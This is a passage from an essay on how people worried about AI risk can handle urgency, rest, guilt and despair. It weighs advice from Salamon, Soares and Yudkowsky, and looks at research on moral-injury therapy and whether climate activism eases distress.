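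In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon suggests asking two questions before giving up any part of ordinary life. The first is how long the emergency will last. Skipping a night's sleep makes sense for a problem that will be over in five hours, but not for one that will take a year. The second is how well we know what to do about it. Someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage can sensibly work very long hours at a mind-numbing job, because she knows that earning the money will solve the problem.

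Salamon says she is fairly ignorant about the timing of AI and wouldn't be surprised if the most dangerous period came in a couple of years or in more than thirty. She is more confident that nobody has an accurate map of how to make AI safe. So she thinks most people who are burning themselves out on a particular plan might contribute at least as much by building general abilities, such as scientific knowledge, practical skills and friendships with people whose word they can trust.

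Her point about time is hard to dispute, but her point about maps is a judgement without data behind it, and it fits some tasks better than others. If a committee votes on Joyce's safety law next Thursday, the deadline is close and the job is clear, so she could reasonably stay up late on Wednesday to ring people. The same reasoning would not justify staying up late all year.

Salamon also has a personal reason for her view. In about 2016 she badly wanted to try for a child, but decided she probably shouldn't, because AI might come soon and she might be able to help. She consulted everyone she thought might have insight. The decision seemed to work for a few years, but she ended up in what she calls "a sort of bleached out depression" and found it hard to care about anything. She can't know how she would have felt otherwise, and she says her advice against shelving such goals is the hardest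 of her opinions to justify. But a person who counts only the hours a child would take from her work overlooks the risk of such a depression.

One commenter liked the essay, which praised rest, but thought many people needed to hear nearly the opposite because they ask too little of themselves and could take on harder things without falling apart. The essay reaches both these people and those who need more rest.

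### Whether rest has to be useful

Salamon mostly defends rest and hobbies as ways of staying capable, and they often are. Suppose Hanna can work fifty hours a week all year, a total of 2,600 hours. If working sixty hours a week would exhaust her after nine months and force her to take three months off, she would work only 2,340 hours.

But the argument justifies rest only when it leads to more work. A colleague who could work sixty hours a week indefinitely would manage 3,120 hours a year, so by this reasoning she has to. A campaigner with a week to live would have no excuse for spending it with his family, because he would have no later work to rest for. And if an evening of cards with her children leaves Joyce no fresher for the campaign, she should have spent it on the phone. People who rest only in order to work may also find it hard to rest, because they keep checking whether the rest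 is helping.

Joyce has better reasons for her evening than its effect on her energy. If she has done her fair share, she is entitled to the evening, and evenings like it are part of what Cullity thinks makes people worth saving. C. S. Lewis makes a similar point about the atomic bomb in a passage that Clara Collier read aloud at a gathering in December 2022 and that Scammell and DivineMango reprint. Lewis wanted people to be doing sensible, human things if the bomb came, such as teaching, listening to music and bathing the children. He doesn't claim that these activities make anyone better at preventing nuclear war.

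Lewis goes wrong when he adds that we were all going to die anyway, because human extinction isn't inevitable. Readers who could help prevent it would have something to do besides the ordinary activities he recommends, such as tennis. His advice suits time that a person doesn't owe to anyone.

The productivity argument can still persuade people who accept no other argument. A manager who believes that the fate of the world depends on next month's report won't care what Hanna is entitled to, but he may listen if she shows him that tired people miss things.

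### Acting without "should"

Nate Soares's series *Replacing Guilt* is about what drives people to work. In an early essay, which he posted as So8res in 2015, he says that guilt or shame is the main motivation for many of the people he knows. Some watch television for hours, feel terrible and work furiously the next day. Others feel guilty whenever they stop working before they drop from exhaustion.

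Soares advises people to stop doing things because they "should" and to do them only if they seem best after some thought. He imagines a sick person who tells himself that he should fetch his medicine. The errand becomes a test of character, so he either goes resentfully or stays in and feels like a failure. If he thinks that he would feel better at work with the medicine, he can see why he is going. Soares expects that people who drop their "shoulds" will still do what matters, because they care about it. Someone who stops forcing himself to clean his room will either find that he doesn't mind the mess or notice that part of him wants it clean.

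The room is a convenient example because nobody else has to live in it. If he had promised a flatmate that he would clean the kitchen, she would have a claim on him even if he never wanted it clean. Soares can answer that keeping the promise would then seem best after some thought, and that he is only advising people not to motivate themselves with guilt. On that reading the advice is sensible, but it is only about motives, and people still have their obligations when they stop feeling them.

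The series has devoted readers. Akash, who had studied psychology for several years and already knew many of the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy, thought that at least a fifth of the people he or she knew should read all of it. A fan's recommendation is limited evidence that the series helps, because it can't show how readers would have felt without it, and people who were unmoved by it had little reason to write about it.

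### Dying with dignity

On April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced that his institute had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, but he really was in despair. He thought humanity was very probably doomed, and he wanted to stop people from giving up. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains that someone who cares about humanity's survival but thinks nothing can secure it may stay in bed all day, or spend a big technology salary on short-term pleasures, rather than do whatever has the best chance of working. Yudkowsky proposed that people instead try to earn humanity some dignity by improving its odds of survival, a goal they can reach even if everyone dies in the end.

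He measured dignity in log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of survival. Raising that chance from 1% to 2% is worth

$$\ln\frac{0.02}{0.98} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.70,$$

which is about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Raising it from 90% to 91% is worth only 0.12. Measured in expected lives, though, the step from 1% to 2% is worth exactly as much as the step from 90% to 91%, and the step from 50% to 67% is worth seventeen times as much. So log odds are a way of keeping score that encourages people who expect to lose. They don't measure how much good anyone has done.

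The gloomy half of Yudkowsky's essay does not apply to Pavel, Hanna and Joyce, who put the risk at 10% and so expect humanity to survive. The other half applies at any level of risk. It is the idea of expected difference, that a small improvement in the odds is worth having even if the effort will probably fail. Yudkowsky also used the essay to discourage desperate schemes. When a reader argued for breaking moral rules for a tiny extra chance, he replied that such plans usually fail anyway and would ruin the reputation of the people best placed to use a stroke of luck.

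The essay didn't help everyone. One reader wrote that it had brought them to tears, and asked how to cope. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, found the phrase demotivating and depressing. He preferred "play to your outs", a card-game expression for looking for the few cards that could still win when you are losing. Scammell and DivineMango quote him as saying that the two phrases differ in connotation, not strategy, so much of the distress may have come from the wording. A climate activist replied to the tearful reader that their group had learned to treat despair as a threat to the campaign. Its members ask which actions energise them and which drain them, and they have found that people can go on without being optimistic.

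In "A Way to Be Okay", Duncan Sabien suggests that people count it as a victory to have done the best they could with what they had. This is nearly the opposite of heroic responsibility, since it doesn't judge people by the result. But hardly anyone has literally done the best they could. Joyce could always have made one more call, and if she judges herself by that standard, she may end up as tired as Elmore's volunteers. Asking whether she did what she owed would be kinder and more accurate.

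### Stepping back

Some people advise anyone who is overwhelmed to leave front-line work altogether. One forum post addresses readers who rush through AI safety papers, breathing heavily, because they feel they must become researchers within months. Its author tells them to stop, take three deep breaths, smile at a mirror and eat some chocolate. The author adds that hurried reading teaches them little and that they could help in other ways, such as by handling tasks that distract researchers.

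A writer called Valentine goes further in a passage that Scammell and DivineMango quote. He argues that someone whose body is in a state of emergency isn't perceiving reality accurately if nothing they do in the next few minutes will affect their survival. That seems too strong. A woman waiting for a biopsy result can't change it, and her alarm may be useless, but she has good reason to be afraid.

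Stepping back would be easy for Joyce, because no one depends on her for work on AI. Hanna's funders rely on her, so she would have to tell them and hand over her unfinished work. Pavel could do a lot of good by stepping back from his job. But if he stops reading about the danger and keeps training models, he will feel better while adding to the danger as much as before.

### What the engineer can't say

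All of this advice could give an excuse to people who should be doing more. Suppose Pavel comes across Elmore's essay at three in the morning. He can truthfully tell himself that he can't stop the race alone, but the danger is still partly his doing, because he helps build the systems he fears.

The other advice doesn't suit Pavel any better. If he drops his "shoulds", the people his work endangers still have a complaint against him. If he credits himself with some dignity for reporting the result on the dashboard, he also has to deduct some for the rest of the year's work. The defence of rest as a way to do more work fails completely in his case, because rest will help him train more powerful models.

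This is a good objection to giving Pavel the same advice as Joyce, but it doesn't make the advice wrong for her. "It isn't my fault" relieves her because it is true, and she would gain nothing from sharing Pavel's guilt. He can use part of the essay too. Having done wrong wouldn't make him worthless, and to put his own conduct right he only has to change his job, not save the world. He is a poor judge of whether he has earned his peace of mind, so he could ask the friend who holds his list of reasons for leaving.

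Guilt is of little use to other people if it never leads to action. A man who has lain awake over his work for three years and changed nothing has suffered a good deal without reducing the danger.

### Therapies for guilt and distress

Therapists who treat moral injury face the same difficulty. After many traumas, a patient can recover partly by learning that she wasn't at fault. *Cognitive therapy for moral injury in post-traumatic stress disorder* warns that the truth about a morally injurious event is often less clear, so a therapist can't always tell a patient this. According to *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat*, researchers in this field regard guilt over one's own wrongdoing as partly appropriate and think it can move people to repair the harm. A therapist might therefore help Joyce see that she did nothing wrong, and help Pavel make amends.

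A treatment called Impact of Killing takes this approach with veterans who killed people in war. Patients write letters, practise forgiving themselves and start acting on their values again, as Burkman, Gloria and colleagues (2022) explain in *Treatment for Moral Injury*. *Moral Injury, Chaplaincy and Mental Health Provider Approaches to Treatment* describes a small randomised trial with 35 male veterans who had post-traumatic stress disorder. Those who had six to eight weekly sessions improved more than those on a waiting list. They had fewer symptoms of trauma, depression and anxiety, and took part in more community events. But because the comparison group was on a waiting list, it's unclear whether the method itself helped or whether talking to a sympathetic person every week was enough.

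The rest of the evidence is also thin. *Moral injury prevention and intervention* reports that 102 university students who had wronged somebody condemned themselves less after working through a book on self-forgiveness. It also cites a review that reached no conclusion about which treatment is best, because many of the studies were poor. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* lists four treatments with at least one randomised or pilot trial behind them. All those trials predate any scale for the symptoms of moral injury, so researchers chose patients by substitutes such as post-traumatic stress.

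These patients also differ from Pavel because they were veterans who had come home from the war, while he goes back to work on Monday. If he learned to forgive himself without changing anything, the treatment would have removed one of his reasons to leave his job.

Treatments for distress about climate change may suit Joyce better, but research on them has barely begun. Lindhe, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress*, say that such therapy had earlier "shown promise", but their own study consists of interviews with nine people who had eight weeks of it. Fleck, Wasmus and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People*, published the plan for a feasibility trial, which tests whether a full trial would be practical. Brief exposure to good news doesn't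 seem to be enough, since a positive "selfie" video did not reduce climate anxiety in a randomised trial, *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* (2025).

### Whether joining others brings relief

People often tell the anxious to take action, preferably with others. The study they cite most readily is *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 284 American students in late 2020. Among students who did little activism, each extra point on a five-point scale of climate anxiety symptoms, such as nightmares about the climate or trouble concentrating, went with about 3.3 more points on a 24-point depression scale. Among the most active students, it went with only 0.9 more, which could easily have been chance. Individual actions such as recycling made no such difference.

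This is a correlation from a single survey, and activism may not have protected anyone. Depression could have kept some students away from meetings. Schwartz and colleagues also tested eight such combinations, four for depression and four for anxiety, and only this one reached the usual threshold, with a p-value of 0.037. If none of the eight effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be

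$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%.$$

The effect accounted for 1.3% of the differences in depression between students. Overall, the active students were no less depressed than the others, and they were more anxious about the climate.

Other correlational studies point the opposite way. *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge* found more distress among people who took collective action and less among those who took individual action. An earlier study found the same pattern after severe bushfires. *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* (2026) found worse mental health among those more involved in activism. *Scoping review* (2026), which covers research on children and young adults, found three studies that linked a sense of hope or agency to more climate worry and two that linked pessimism or a lack of confidence to more worry.

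The best evidence comes from following the same people over time. Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026), in *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action*, surveyed 241 people in Britain aged 16 to 35, of whom 151 were environmental activists or volunteers. After six months, adjusting for each person's starting point, the activists and volunteers had higher wellbeing than the rest and felt more hopeful and more connected to other people. They were also more distressed about the climate, but this increase came only from the activists. After a year, relative to the others, the activists and volunteers' climate distress and the trouble it caused them had fallen below the starting level, and their wellbeing was still somewhat higher.

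These results are encouraging but fragile. The gain in wellbeing shrank from 5.6 points at six months to 2.2 at twelve, when the margin of error was almost as large as the gain itself. By then the two groups no longer differed clearly in hope, connectedness or general psychological distress. Only 127 people completed the last survey, and people whom activism had made miserable may have dropped out, although Thompson and colleagues tried to correct for this. The study is also observational, and everyone in the activist group was already involved when it began, so it can't show what happens to a person who joins. The second survey fell in a very hot summer when British activists were facing long prison sentences, which could explain some of the distress.

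Several activists said in discussion groups that finding others who cared had made them feel less isolated. Joyce, who has nobody on her ward to talk to about AI, might feel the same in a local campaign. She might also become more frightened of AI for a while, because she would hear about it every Tuesday. If so, she should consider how she is sleeping and whether she enjoys the company before deciding that the campaign is bad for her.
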